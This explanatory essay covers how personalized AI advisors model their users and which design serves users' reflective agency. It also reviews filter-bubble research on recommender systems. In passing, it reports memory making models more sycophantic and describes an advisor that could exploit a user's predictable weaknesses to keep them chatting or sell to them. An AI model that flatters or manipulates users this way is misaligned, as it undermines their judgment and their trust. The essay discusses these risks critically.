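# Designing personalized AI advisors that strengthen the user's own judgment

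## What a personalized AI advisor is and how it models its user

A personalized AI advisor is an AI system that advises a person on life or ethical choices and adapts its advice to what it has recorded or inferred about them. The best-known examples are the general-purpose assistants ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (from Anthropic) and Gemini (from Google). Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it is given, and each can now keep notes on its users across conversations. The system's *user model* is everything it stores or infers about a person and uses to shape its replies. The *provider* is the company that trains the system, runs it and earns money from it.

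These notes save people from explaining their lives repeatedly, and advice that takes account of a sick parent or a large debt is usually better than generic advice. But the notes also show where a person is easily pleased or swayed. So a designer has to ask whether they add to the user's *reflective agency*, which is the capacity to examine one's motives and values, revise them for reasons, and act on the result. An advisor could reduce this capacity even if it is accurate and popular.

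### What people ask

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found in real chat logs that people increasingly hand AI questions like whether to risk quitting a job or whether a relationship is the right one. Some users want an interpretation of themselves or somebody else. Others want a moral verdict or a decision, and some want the finished text of a difficult message.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a count. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and had an automatic classifier pick out those in which people asked what they specifically should do in their own lives. About 38,000 qualified, or roughly 6 percent. Health and wellness made up 27 percent of these, career 26 percent, relationships 12 percent and personal finance 11 percent. Ethics had a category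 of its own and did not reach the top four, which probably says more about filing than about life: a question about a new job goes under "career" even when the hard part is what the asker owes to other people. (Claude's users are also not a representative sample of anybody, as Anthropic acknowledges.)

Surveys give only a rough picture of how many people use AI for advice, because neither of the two below measures advice separately. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, used a broader category and found that 27 percent of US adults use AI for social, emotional and personal purposes. Those purposes include amusement and role-play as well as advice on relationships or life choices.

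### Where the record comes from

A language model by itself retains nothing between conversations. It answers using the text in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once. Personalization mostly means choosing what else to put in that window besides the question.

The crudest method is to give the model all of the user's data. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) built such a chatbot for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 college students typed their ordinary queries into one continuous conversation, and the model received the full history each time. The average history contained 90 queries and 34,416 tokens (the word fragments that models read). At that pace, a million-token context window would hold a little over a year of conversation. But Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's account of how Gemini personalizes,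 notes that one user's emails and photos often exceed a window of that size by orders of magnitude.

Providers therefore distill. A *memory profile* is a short text summary of the user, drawn from earlier conversations and given to the model with each new question. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a test of how models use such profiles, write the arrangement down formally. The memory of user $u$ is a set of statements,

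$$\mathcal{M}_u = \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}.$$

When the user asks a question $q$, the system appends it to $\mathcal{M}_u$ to form the prompt $p = [\mathcal{M}_u \,\|\, q]$, and the model produces a reply $y \sim f_\theta(\cdot \mid p)$. The model's parameters $\theta$, the numbers fixed by training, are the same for every user. All the personalization is in $\mathcal{M}_u$, which is ordinary text, so a person can read and correct it.

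The alternative to sending the whole profile is retrieval, in which the system searches a larger store and inserts only what looks relevant. Claude can search old chats this way. Google calls its version "context packing," in which Gemini looks through a user's data and assembles the useful pieces for one question.

Users provide some of the record by filling in forms. ChatGPT has custom instructions, where users write what it should take into account, and Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory* describes a workplace profile in which people enter their name, role and industry while the system infers their stylistic preferences. Much more can come from linked accounts. Gemini can use Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search, Maps and YouTube history, among other sources, according to a Google help page. These connections are off until the user turns them on, according to *Gemini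 introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026). Users can also import a profile from another assistant. Google's *Make the switch* invites them to have their old assistant write a summary of them, including its guesses about them, and paste it into Gemini.

Fine-tuning instead changes $\theta$ itself by training the model further on one person's writing. Jain and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that fine-tuned models on individuals' social media data, and many participants called the resulting models creepy or invasive. The three providers' memory pages describe no such step for individual users. This is probably for the best, because nobody can look through a model's parameters and delete a mistaken claim about the user.

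The comparison below covers the main assistants as of late 2026. It draws on Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and, for Gemini's newest feature, Keverenge's *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (2026).

| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | Separate topics, saved during the chat | A continually updated summary, or an explicit list in the older version | "Personalized insights" from past chats, plus saved instructions |
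| What else it can draw on | Search of old chats, on paid plans | Past chats, uploaded files, connected apps such as Gmail | Connected Google apps |
| Health, religion, politics | Not saved unless the user opts in | Can enter memory if the user mentions them | May use sensitive details from chats |
| What the user can inspect | Every topic, with edit and delete | A summary that may omit details, and some of the sources behind a reply | A summary sorted into categories, with a history of changes |

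These features change quickly. Claude used to summarize conversations after they ended, but in August 2026 it began saving topics mid-chat, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Gemini's summary dates from November and is officially for US subscribers only. ChatGPT uses a background process called "dreaming" to pick useful facts out of old chats. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI figures showing that factual recall rose from 67.9 percent in 2025 to 82.8 percent in 2026, and adherence to users' preferences from 55.3 to 71.3 percent. Better recall makes a profile more faithful to what the user said or did, but it doesn't determine which of those things should count.

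Removing information from an AI advisor's memory is harder than it looks from the edit buttons. Deleting a Claude conversation does not delete the memories that came from it. To remove a fact that Gemini got from a linked account, the user must delete every chat that mentions it and disconnect the app.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a woman says that her evenings belong to her family, but she works late on 60 percent of them. Her employer has offered her a promotion, and she asks her assistant whether to accept it.

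The assistant already holds a profile when she types the question. Suppose that it includes these lines:

- Evenings are for family.
- Works late on 60 percent of evenings.
- Wants to run a department one day.
- Ambitious; puts career first.

She said the first in a chat last spring, and the second comes from her linked calendar. She mentioned the third once, while asking for help with a performance review. The system inferred the fourth from months of her questions about slide decks and difficult colleagues.

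Next the system chooses which parts of the profile to send to the model. It can send all four lines or search for the ones most relevant to the question. A common search technique turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and then picks the stored lines whose numbers are closest to the question's. A question about a promotion is closer in subject to running a department than to family evenings, so the line about family evenings may never reach the model, even though she would consider it decisive.

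The system then adds the selected lines to her question, and the model writes a reply. If the system selects only the last two lines, the reply will probably be encouraging and cover growth and how to negotiate the salary. If it also selects the first line, the reply might include a question about how many evenings the new role would take, even though the job is the same.

Finally, the system updates the profile. It might add that she is weighing a promotion. Or it might add that she has decided to take the job, because she thanked it and asked for help with an acceptance email. If it adds the second line, later prompts will include it, even when she comes back next week still undecided.

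### Four things the profile can confuse

The four lines record different kinds of information. Working late is a *habit*, something a person does regularly whether or not they endorse it on reflection. Keeping evenings for family is a *stated value*, something a person says matters to them. Running a department is part of her *aspirational self*, the person she wants to become. That self may be vague or contradictory, since she may equally want to be the parent who is always home for dinner. "Puts career first" is the system's guess. The formal description above includes all four as members of $\mathcal{M}_u$, and its notation doesn't distinguish between them.

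The easiest mistake is to treat a habit as a value. Woodward, who runs the Gemini app at Google, gives the example of a man with hundreds of photos of himself at a golf course. Gemini might assume that he loves golf, when he loves his son and goes along for the boy's sake. Venkatachary's example of a restaurant search mixes habits with values even before any error occurs. Gemini looks at where the user has eaten and at the "aspirational spots" the user has saved, and it uses past reservations to infer what the user loves. This is harmless for choosing dinner, but the same reasoning applied to the woman's calendar would lead an advisor to conclude that she loves working late.

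Her 60 percent has several possible explanations. She may be choosing work over home without admitting it, or she may have a manager who schedules calls at six. The figure may also be wrong, since Venkatachary reports that Gemini often treats a booking as a completed action and misses the later cancellation. Still, the advisor shouldn't discard the habit and trust only the stated value. People say that evenings are for family partly because they feel they should, and three late evenings in five are some evidence of her priorities. The profile has to label and keep both the stated value and the habit, because she needs advice about the gap between them.

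Guesses cause a different problem because they look like facts once recorded. Venkatachary lists cases in which a system infers a taste for heavy metal from concert tickets the user bought for a brother, or suggests an anniversary dinner after the couple has separated. Corrections do not always last. A user who says "I don't usually eat steak" may still get a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

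Facts from one area of a user's life can matter to a question about another. In the promotion example, the user's question is about work, but the most important line in her profile is about her family. An advisor that used notes on each subject only for questions about that subject would miss that line. Such a restriction would address a real problem, which Pulipaka and colleagues call *cross-domain leakage*, in which stored facts from an unrelated area of life distort a reply. They found a median failure rate of 53 percent across 18 models, though they searched for cases that make models fail, so this does not estimate how often leakage happens in ordinary use. They do not count relevant borrowing between areas as a failure.

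### Three dangers

The first danger is that the advisor reinforces habits. If the woman's profile describes her as someone who puts her career first, the advice will favor the promotion, the promotion will bring more late evenings, and her calendar will then match the profile. In this *feedback loop*, which can arise without anyone intending it, the system's suggestions change the user's behavior, and the system then treats the changed behavior as the user's preference. Jain and colleagues found that memory can also make a model quicker to agree with its user, which would strengthen the loop.

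An advisor can also use a profile to exploit the user's predictable weaknesses. Months of conversation might show that she says yes when someone praises her, or gives in late at night when she is tired. An advisor built to help her would use this to suggest sleeping on the decision. One built to keep her chatting, or to sell her a career course, could use the same facts to choose when to press her. That would be *manipulation*, influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making, usually without their awareness.

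The third danger is that the advisor pushes the provider's values. Some of this is unavoidable, because somebody has to decide what good advice looks like. When Anthropic set out to make Claude less flattering about relationships, for instance, it had another copy of Claude grade sample replies against the company's own written principles. The aim was good, but the company chose it for everyone who asks. Cheng and colleagues warn that if many people defer to the same few systems on similar personal questions, the providers gain disproportionate influence over what those people value. Commercial interest could add to this. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and will clearly announce any change, but this is only its current policy. The woman can delete "puts career first" in her settings, but her memory page does not list the provider's leanings, which are in $\theta$ or in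 instructions that the provider writes.

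## Deciding whose values the advisor should serve

The entries in the profile of the woman with the promotion offer conflict, and no technique for storing or searching them will settle which should count. The designer first has to decide whether to base the advice on principles the woman selects, her own reasoning, the pattern of her past choices, or a moral outlook that someone else has worked out. Philosophers have proposed an advisor of each kind. Most of the proposals predate chatbots with memory. They grew out of a debate about moral enhancement, the project of making people morally better, in which earlier suggestions included drugs and brain stimulation. Software appealed to these writers partly because a person can ignore its advice.

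### Principles the user selects

Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, proposed a program that asks users to pick values from a list and rank them, then recommends the option that best matches the ranking. It would also monitor for conditions that make people reason badly, such as stress or lack of sleep. They argued that it would preserve the variety of moral views, since each user supplies the ranking, and would increase users' autonomy by helping them overcome ordinary psychological limits.

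Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, modeled their advisor on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who knows every non-moral fact, has no stake in the outcome, is free of passion and judges consistently. The advisor would aim for these qualities but take its moral criteria from the user, so all its advice would have the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do x." For instance, a user who cares about animals would learn which restaurant best suits that concern and how the others compare. A user without a moral theory could answer questions about various situations, and the program would work out rules from the answers.

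Both designs assume that people already have settled values and choose badly because of missing facts, haste, bias or weak will. This is plausible for someone choosing eggs in a supermarket, but less so for the woman, who can easily name family and career as values but struggles to rank them.

Giubilini and Savulescu thought the advice could also help here by provoking disagreement. The program might tell a utilitarian (someone who thinks the right act is whichever produces the most well-being overall) to give away half her income. She could give a third instead, or decide that the theory asks too much and adopt a milder one. Philosophers call the result *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which a person has adjusted her principles and particular judgments to fit each other.

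Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, doubted that many users would do this. After setting her values, the user only has to accept or reject the result, and she need not understand how her values led to it. If the program stopped working, she might make no better decisions than before she used it. Savulescu and Maslen had themselves conceded that the program could encourage deference.

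O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, described a similar problem in terms of reasons. In their example, Flora is unsure about eating meat, and her grandmother has lovingly cooked her a chicken. Suppose Flora's own values favor eating it, but she eats it only because her advisor recommended it. She hasn't seen that accepting the dish would show respect, so her act may lack moral worth, and she will be no better prepared for the next such dinner. O'Neill and colleagues doubted that anyone could translate the computation behind the advice into reasons a person could use. Today's language models remove part of this difficulty because they give fluent reasons for anything they recommend. Flora can weigh a reason on its merits even if it played no role in producing the recommendation, but then she can't learn from it why the system favored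 that option.

### Questions instead of recommendations

Lara and Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant. The user first gives her own answer to a moral problem, and the assistant then tests it, drawing on scientific databases, dictionaries, logic and the work of ethicists. It checks whether the facts support her view, whether her key words have other meanings, whether her conclusion follows, and how far she departs from common opinion. Sample questions include "What makes you think that?" and "Why do you think this is the best reason?" It would also use sensors to warn her when she is too tired to decide well. The user would make the final decision, and the assistant would then advise her on how to carry it out.

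This design treats the user as a reasoner whose values can change in conversation. The assistant doesn't need a list of her values or a history of her choices, so it would ask two people who gave the same answer much the same questions.

An advisor still needs values to choose which questions to ask. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, pointed out that an emphasis on logical rigor may favor one theory of what moral judgments are and leave too little room for emotion. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, asked what would determine an assistant's questions and objections if it had no values.

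Lara and Deckers also wanted users to trust the assistant more than they would a human partner, and suggested matching its language to the user's personality and mood. This is an odd goal for an assistant meant to leave the decision with the user, since a likable assistant makes both good and bad arguments harder to resist. Lara and Deckers also admitted that clearer reasoning does not cure a weak will, though they hoped good arguments and vivid simulations of the consequences would motivate people. If the woman already believes she should leave work at six but stays anyway, further questions about her beliefs may not help much.

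### A model trained on the user's past

Giubilini, Savulescu and colleagues thought earlier proposals, including their own, relied too much on fixed values or on what people can say about themselves. They proposed iSAGE ("individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics"), a "digital ethical twin" of the user. It would be a language model fine-tuned on text the user selects, such as ethical reflections, social media posts, questionnaire answers and conversations about dilemmas. Email, financial data and fitness trackers could keep it up to date.

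The advisor would typically tell the user that the kind of person who made her past choices ranks certain values above others, and would therefore probably choose one option over another. It would also state its confidence and list the factors behind its estimate. The user could reject the description, but deciding whether it fits would make her think about who she is.

The design assumes that the self is fairly stable over months but can change over years, and that people partly discover who they are and partly shape themselves through their choices. On this view, people learn what they value by observing their own behavior as well as through introspection, so an advisor with a long record of that behavior could notice what they overlook or misremember.

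An example in the proposal shows how this can go wrong. Alex cares deeply about her family, but she visits her parents less because her new job has long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE would notice the gap from her calendar and email and suggest video calls, which is useful. It would also tell her that family and loyalty had become "less dominant values" for her relative to career. But her calendar shows only that her job has long hours, which doesn't mean her values have changed. Because iSAGE is fine-tuned, Alex could not delete the mistake as she could delete a line in a memory profile. Giubilini and colleagues presented iSAGE as hypothetical and untested, and acknowledged that its descriptions might become self-fulfilling.

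Keeping such a detailed moral record is also dangerous. O'Neill and colleagues imagined a landlord who wants to know whether an applicant respects property, and a person who wonders whether their fiancée secretly thinks occasional cheating is acceptable. Employers, divorce lawyers and governments would be interested too. Patterns among users could also expose the likely views of people who never used the system. Giubilini and colleagues suggested running the model on the user's own computer, which would protect her from a breach at the provider but perhaps not from a court order or a jealous spouse.

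### An advisor with a creed of its own

A generic advisor guides everyone from the same outlook. Lang's examples include Father Justin, a chatbot that offered advice on the Catholic faith, and DigiDan, a language model fine-tuned on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (2016), Klincewicz proposed a program that would argue with users from theories such as Kantianism or utilitarianism. He thought Savulescu and Maslen's version was not robust enough to guide what people do.

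The designers supply the moral doctrine, and the system applies it to the user's problem and defends the result. This approach assumes that a person can recognize a moral truth she didn't start with and may need to hear about it from outside, and it gives her own past no special authority.

Some writers went further and proposed that machines make the moral decisions. Lara and Deckers objected that people do not agree on which moral theory to install. The Moral Machine experiment, which questioned more than two million people about dilemmas for driverless cars, found that judgments varied significantly between cultures. Lara and Deckers also argued that a fixed code would stop moral progress and that people who only obeyed it would lose the skill of moral reasoning. Volkman and Gabriels, in *Ai moral enhancement*, added that treating AI as an oracle presumes knowledge that people are still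 working out. These objections have less force when a creed is used only to give advice.

The line between a built-in creed and a selected one is not sharp, because a user can select an advisor that has a creed built in. Giubilini and Savulescu imagined a person who wants to be a good Catholic but doesn't know which principle applies. She could choose an advisor that Catholic experts had programmed.

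### Testing the case for personalization

Lang argued that a personalized advisor is better than a generic one because it can start from what the user already believes, suit the person who has to decide, and change as she does.

The claim about starting points answers what Lang called the *bootstrapping problem*. A person has little reason to choose a Calvinist advisor over a Stoic one unless she already leans that way. Most people hold no single theory and find value in many things, so an advisor that starts from their own mixture has an obvious advantage. But the Catholic in the example above has already chosen, so she doesn't have this problem. Starting from a user's beliefs also does nothing to make those beliefs good. Lang considered an aspiring eugenicist who sincerely wants to rid humanity of disability, by coercion if necessary. A personalized advisor might strengthen his resolve.

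Giubilini and Savulescu proposed "moral filters," which a panel of experts would help to set and which would, for example, stop the program from advising anyone to kill or steal. Filters can't do much about shallow values. Lang's example is the large share of young Americans who want to be online influencers. A personalized advisor might encourage that ambition and any vanity behind it. Lang replied that a good advisor would make users examine their values, and that bad values may not survive much examination. That may be true, but he offered no evidence for it, and practice in argument can also make a person better at defending a bad view. Some filters seem necessary, but each one puts someone else's values back into the advisor.

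Even an advisor meant to serve only the user's values would be shaped by other people's. O'Neill and colleagues argued that full personalization is impossible, because designers and companies decide which options a system presents and in what order, and users cannot reconstruct all those decisions. Users therefore have no good way to confirm that the system serves their values rather than someone else's. Lang accepted part of this. The advisor he proposed would need a theory of how a real change of values differs from weakness of will, and it could not leave that theory to the user. An advisor can therefore be only more or less neutral, and its designer should at least tell users which value commitments remain.

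Lang is more convincing when he says that advice should fit a particular person. Someone deciding on end-of-life care for a parent gets little from a general statement about autonomy and beneficence. But much of this is an argument for knowing the user's circumstances, and a Catholic advisor could consider her father's illness as well as any other advisor could. Her own values matter more in what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices, where neither option is better overall and the person has to commit to one. An advisor with a record of her earlier choices could then remind her what she committed to and why.

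An advisor should not infer what its user should decide. Queloz has argued that a person's values do not form a consistent system from which one can work out what to do, and objected that a personalized model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide." Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, preferred generalist advisors because such decisions are personal, while Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, found fundamental limits in both kinds. Lang replied that the objection defeats only advisors that dictate. He proposed "co-reasoning," a dialogue in which user and advisor owe each other reasons and the user decides. This meets the objection if the advisor does not share its forecasts with the user. An accurate prediction that a woman will take a job gives her no reason to take it, but it could still sway her, particularly if she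 thinks the machine knows her better than she does. Lang recognized this danger and thought it greatest for isolated and impressionable users.

The claim about growth is the weakest. Lang supposed that designers would never update a generic advisor's doctrine, so a user with new doubts would hear the same defense every time. That could be stifling, but people also develop their views by arguing with a stubborn opponent, and they can always walk away. Personalization also risks stagnation. O'Neill and colleagues warned that a user might change less with an advisor than without one. Whether she grows depends on which of her changes the advisor accepts, a difficulty Lang named the Anchoring Problem.

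A further worry is moral solipsism, in which a person hears only her own values repeated back to her. Lang replied that many aspirations involve other people, so an advisor that helps someone become a more attentive parent is unlikely to tell her to see less of her children. This reply doesn't help a user whose ideal is complete self-reliance, and Lang was content to blame the ideal. Giubilini and Savulescu suggested, more practically, sharing the software with a partner or close friends so that it could take their values into account. The woman's family will also live with her decision, but her profile contains nothing in their own words.

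Queloz's *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) raises a political version of the worry, that personalization can turn an injustice into a private project of self-improvement. If the woman's manager schedules calls at six for the whole team, tips on managing her time won't address the cause. Queloz wanted preventing domination to be the first priority, and wanted the public to be able to contest the norms such systems apply. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025), Lang replied that his blueprint, if honored, should rule out interference by third parties. Whether it is honored, though, depends on the provider.

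### What makes a judgment the user's own

Supporters of very different designs say that theirs respects the user's autonomy, so a designer needs a definition of autonomy that distinguishes these designs. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argued that AI should increase people's capacity "to reflectively decide for themselves" instead of directly influencing their behavior. This is close to reflective agency, an idea that owes much to Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person."

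Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to be moved by that want. An addict who wants the drug but also wants that desire to lose its hold on him is at odds with himself, unlike a contented addict. For Frankfurt, the important question is whether a person acts on the desires she wants to act on. The woman's calendar shows the same 60 percent whether she stays at her desk until nine wishing that the pull of home were stronger or stays because she is glad that her work absorbs her.

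Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that a desire about a desire is just another desire. If a person's wish to go home counts as her own only when she endorses it, then the endorsement seems to need endorsing too, and so on without end. Frankfurt had said that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire, but a critic can ask what gives that commitment its authority. Watson looked instead to a person's judgments about what is worth doing, which can conflict with what she wants. This is a good reason for a user model to keep stated values separate from preferences.

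Both accounts have trouble with desires and judgments that other people have shaped. The woman may have grown up hearing that a good mother is home by six, or spent ten years in a firm that praises people who answer email at midnight. Either could leave her with desires she endorses and judgments she sincerely makes. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), John Christman therefore asked how a person came to have a desire. On his account, roughly, a desire is her own if she would not have resisted the process that produced it, had she paid attention to that process and reflected without deceiving herself. But other people also helped shape her standards for what to resist, and if autonomy required values free of such influence, no one would be autonomous.

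These objections do not rule out designing for reflective agency, because people have that capacity to different degrees. A person can exercise it by questioning one value in light of her others and asking where it came from, even if she has no final desire that settles all the others and her upbringing shaped her. The designer can then compare her with and without the advisor. Can she explain her decision without repeating what the advisor told her? Would she stand by it if she saw how the system had selected and framed its points? The second question matters because an advisor she consults every week becomes part of her history, as her upbringing did.

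### Four answers to the promotion

An advisor that applies selected principles would have the woman rank family against career. If she put family first and the new job meant more late evenings, the advisor would recommend declining. If she put career first, it would probably recommend accepting. Either way, she would have to do the hard part, the ranking, herself before the advisor could recommend anything.

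The Socratic assistant would recommend neither. It would ask for her provisional answer. It might then ask what "evenings are for family" means, whether she knows the new hours or is guessing, and why her reason for refusing this job doesn't apply to her current one. It would learn about the 60 percent only if she brought it up.

iSAGE would have that figure from her calendar. It would probably tell her that a person with her record puts career first and would accept, and it would also point out the gap between her evenings and her stated value. The gap is worth showing her, but the forecast is better left out.

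A Catholic advisor would probably start from the user's duties to her family, and a utilitarian one from the effects on everyone concerned, including the people she would manage. Either could raise a consideration that her profile lacks, and neither would decide how much something should count just from the fact that she cares about it.

For a designer who wants to strengthen reflective agency, the best choice is probably to combine the Socratic assistant's questions with a personal record that the user can correct, within a few published moral limits. That advisor would show her the line about evenings next to the 60 percent and ask what explains the difference. It could also ask what her family thinks.

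## What recommender systems show about reinforcement and narrowing

An advisor that draws on a record of its user's past could reinforce the habits it contains. Chatbots with memory are too new for anyone to have observed this over years. The closest comparison with a longer history is the *recommender system*, a program that chooses which videos, songs or posts a person sees, usually by predicting from past behavior what that person will click on or play. Researchers have tested these systems on large numbers of people and found clearer effects on behavior than on opinion, where most effects were smaller than critics had feared.

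### What "filter bubble" means

Much of the fear that personalization narrows what people see goes back to Eli Pariser, an internet activist whose 2011 book *The Filter Bubble* warned that it would give everyone "a unique universe of information." He expected people to indoctrinate themselves with their own ideas, encounter fewer new ones by chance, and see more gossip and other attention-grabbing material. He illustrated these different harms with anecdotes but didn't give a definition that researchers could measure.

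*What are Filter Bubbles Really?* (Michiels, Leysen and colleagues, 2022) defines a technological filter bubble as "a decrease in the diversity of a user's recommendations over time" that results from choices by the system's stakeholders. The diversity can be of any kind, such as topic or political slant. A feed that was narrow from the start therefore counts as a bubble only if it gets narrower, whether or not the user's opinions change. *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (Strecker, Bekavac and colleagues, 2025) quotes this definition and adds that people also narrow their own feeds by following their interests or social groups.

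Researchers use the term "filter bubble" for different things. Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, analyzed 40 studies and found that some looked for narrowing in the recommendations, others in what people clicked or played, and others in what people wanted or thought. A designer should likewise separate three claims, because an experiment can support one and contradict another: that personalization narrows what people see, that it changes what they believe, and that it entrenches what they do.

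### Narrower feeds and narrower listening

Facebook users tend to see more from sources that share their politics than from opposing ones, but few see only like-minded sources. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, examined data on active adult users in the US in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4 percent of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7 percent from sources on the other side. Only about one user in five got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. These figures don't establish a filter bubble, in the sense of recommendations narrowing what users see over time, because they cover a single period and include content from friends and pages the users chose themselves.

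An experiment on Spotify isolated the effect of personalization better. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. Each saw a shelf of ten podcasts. For some users, a neural network picked the ten based mainly on their music history. The others saw the podcasts most popular among people of their age, gender and country. Over two weeks, the personalized shelf raised podcast streams per user by 28.9 percent.

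To measure variety, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

$$H_i = -\sum_{c} s_{ci}\,\ln s_{ci}$$

Here $s_{ci}$ is the share of user $i$'s streams that fall in category $c$, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who plays only true crime scores 0, and someone who divides their listening equally between true crime and comedy scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Among people who played at least one podcast, the average score was 11.5 percent lower with the personalized shelf, so each person heard less variety on average. Diversity across users rose by 6 percent, which means people had less listening in common.

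The drop in individual variety is weak evidence of narrowing, because new listeners could lower the average even if nobody's taste had narrowed. The personalized shelf attracted people who would otherwise have played nothing, and they streamed only about 1.5 podcasts each. Most podcasts carry a single category label, so a person who plays just one usually gets a variety score of 0. Holtz and colleagues do not treat the drop as a causal effect on individual users.

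The earlier studies that Holtz and colleagues review reached different results. Anderson and colleagues found that the music Spotify users chose for themselves was more diverse than what they heard through its algorithms, and that people whose listening broadened did so by relying less on the algorithms. That may only mean that people who want variety go looking for it. Users with diverse habits were also less likely to leave, which gives Spotify a commercial reason to care about diversity. In a field experiment by Claussen and colleagues, personalization reduced the variety of what individuals consumed, even in unpersonalized sections of the website. Lee and Hosanagar, by contrast, found that individual variety held steady or rose, while variety across all users fell. Personalization can narrow what a person consumes, but whether it does seems to depend on the algorithm, the setting and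 the measure.

### Separating the user's choices from the algorithm's

A one-sided viewing history could come from the recommender or from the viewer. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, separated the two with automated YouTube accounts. They took 125 viewing histories from a large panel of real users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always playing the top video in the sidebar. The researchers scored the videos for partisanship and subtracted:

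$$\hat{y}^{\text{pref}} = y^{\text{expr}} - y^{\text{alg}}$$

The term $y^{\text{expr}}$ is the partisanship of what the real person watched, and $y^{\text{alg}}$ is the partisanship of what a bot watched by following recommendations. A positive gap means that the person's own choices were more partisan than the recommendations. The average gap was positive under all three rules. It was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers, so the recommender was, if anything, moderating them.

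This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender was not pulling these viewers toward extremes in early 2023. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019, and nobody can rerun the test on the old one. It is weaker evidence about where the viewers' tastes came from, because earlier recommendations may have helped form them, and the subtraction treats them as the viewers' own preferences.

The same researchers tested how fast recommendations adjust when a viewer's habits change. Bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, and after roughly 30 of these the sidebar had almost no far-right recommendations left. The homepage still had a few after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar. Parts of the same service can therefore differ in how quickly they reflect a person's new interests.

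In a different test, the recommender had more influence. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) had 2,142 frequent users install a browser extension for a month. For one group, the extension spent two weeks playing videos from reliable, politically balanced news channels in a hidden tab. This added the videos to the users' YouTube viewing history, although the users had not watched them. YouTube then recommended more news, the users watched more of it, and the change outlasted the intervention. Another group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, with a link to YouTube's news section. The banner had no observable effect. Over the month, recommendations affected viewing more strongly than viewing affected later recommendations.

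These findings are compatible. People with a strong taste will seek out more of what they like than the recommender offers, as the far-right viewers did, and people with no particular interest in news may still watch it when it is on the screen.

### Effects on opinion

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments that Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran with 8,883 people in total on a site they built to resemble YouTube. In three of the experiments, participants watched a starting video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose each following video from four recommendations. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched on the slanted version of the site, compared with two on the balanced version.

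The slant changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. On the slanted site, the share of liberal videos among conservatives' choices was 12 percentage points lower, about the drop random clicking would have produced. In one of the three experiments, conservatives ended up 0.03 further right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 further right. Most of the other differences in opinion were too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos, and a series that grew steadily more extreme had no more effect than one that stayed at the same level.

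The method could detect persuasion, since the choice of starting video slightly shifted moderates' views. But sessions averaged 23 minutes, and the recommendations did not depend on anyone's viewing history. The experiments tested slanted recommendations, which are only one possible result of personalization.

Meta, which owns Facebook, worked with academics on longer experiments around the 2020 US election. In one, Nyhan and colleagues had Facebook show 23,377 consenting users less content from like-minded friends, pages and groups for three months. Such content made up 36.2 percent of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7 percent for the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). Treated users also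 became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw, which may have offset part of the change.

In a companion experiment, Facebook and Instagram users saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of the order chosen by the algorithm. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, according to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from a research institute at George Washington University. A third experiment reduced the number of reshared posts users saw. Political attitudes stayed the same in all three experiments, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

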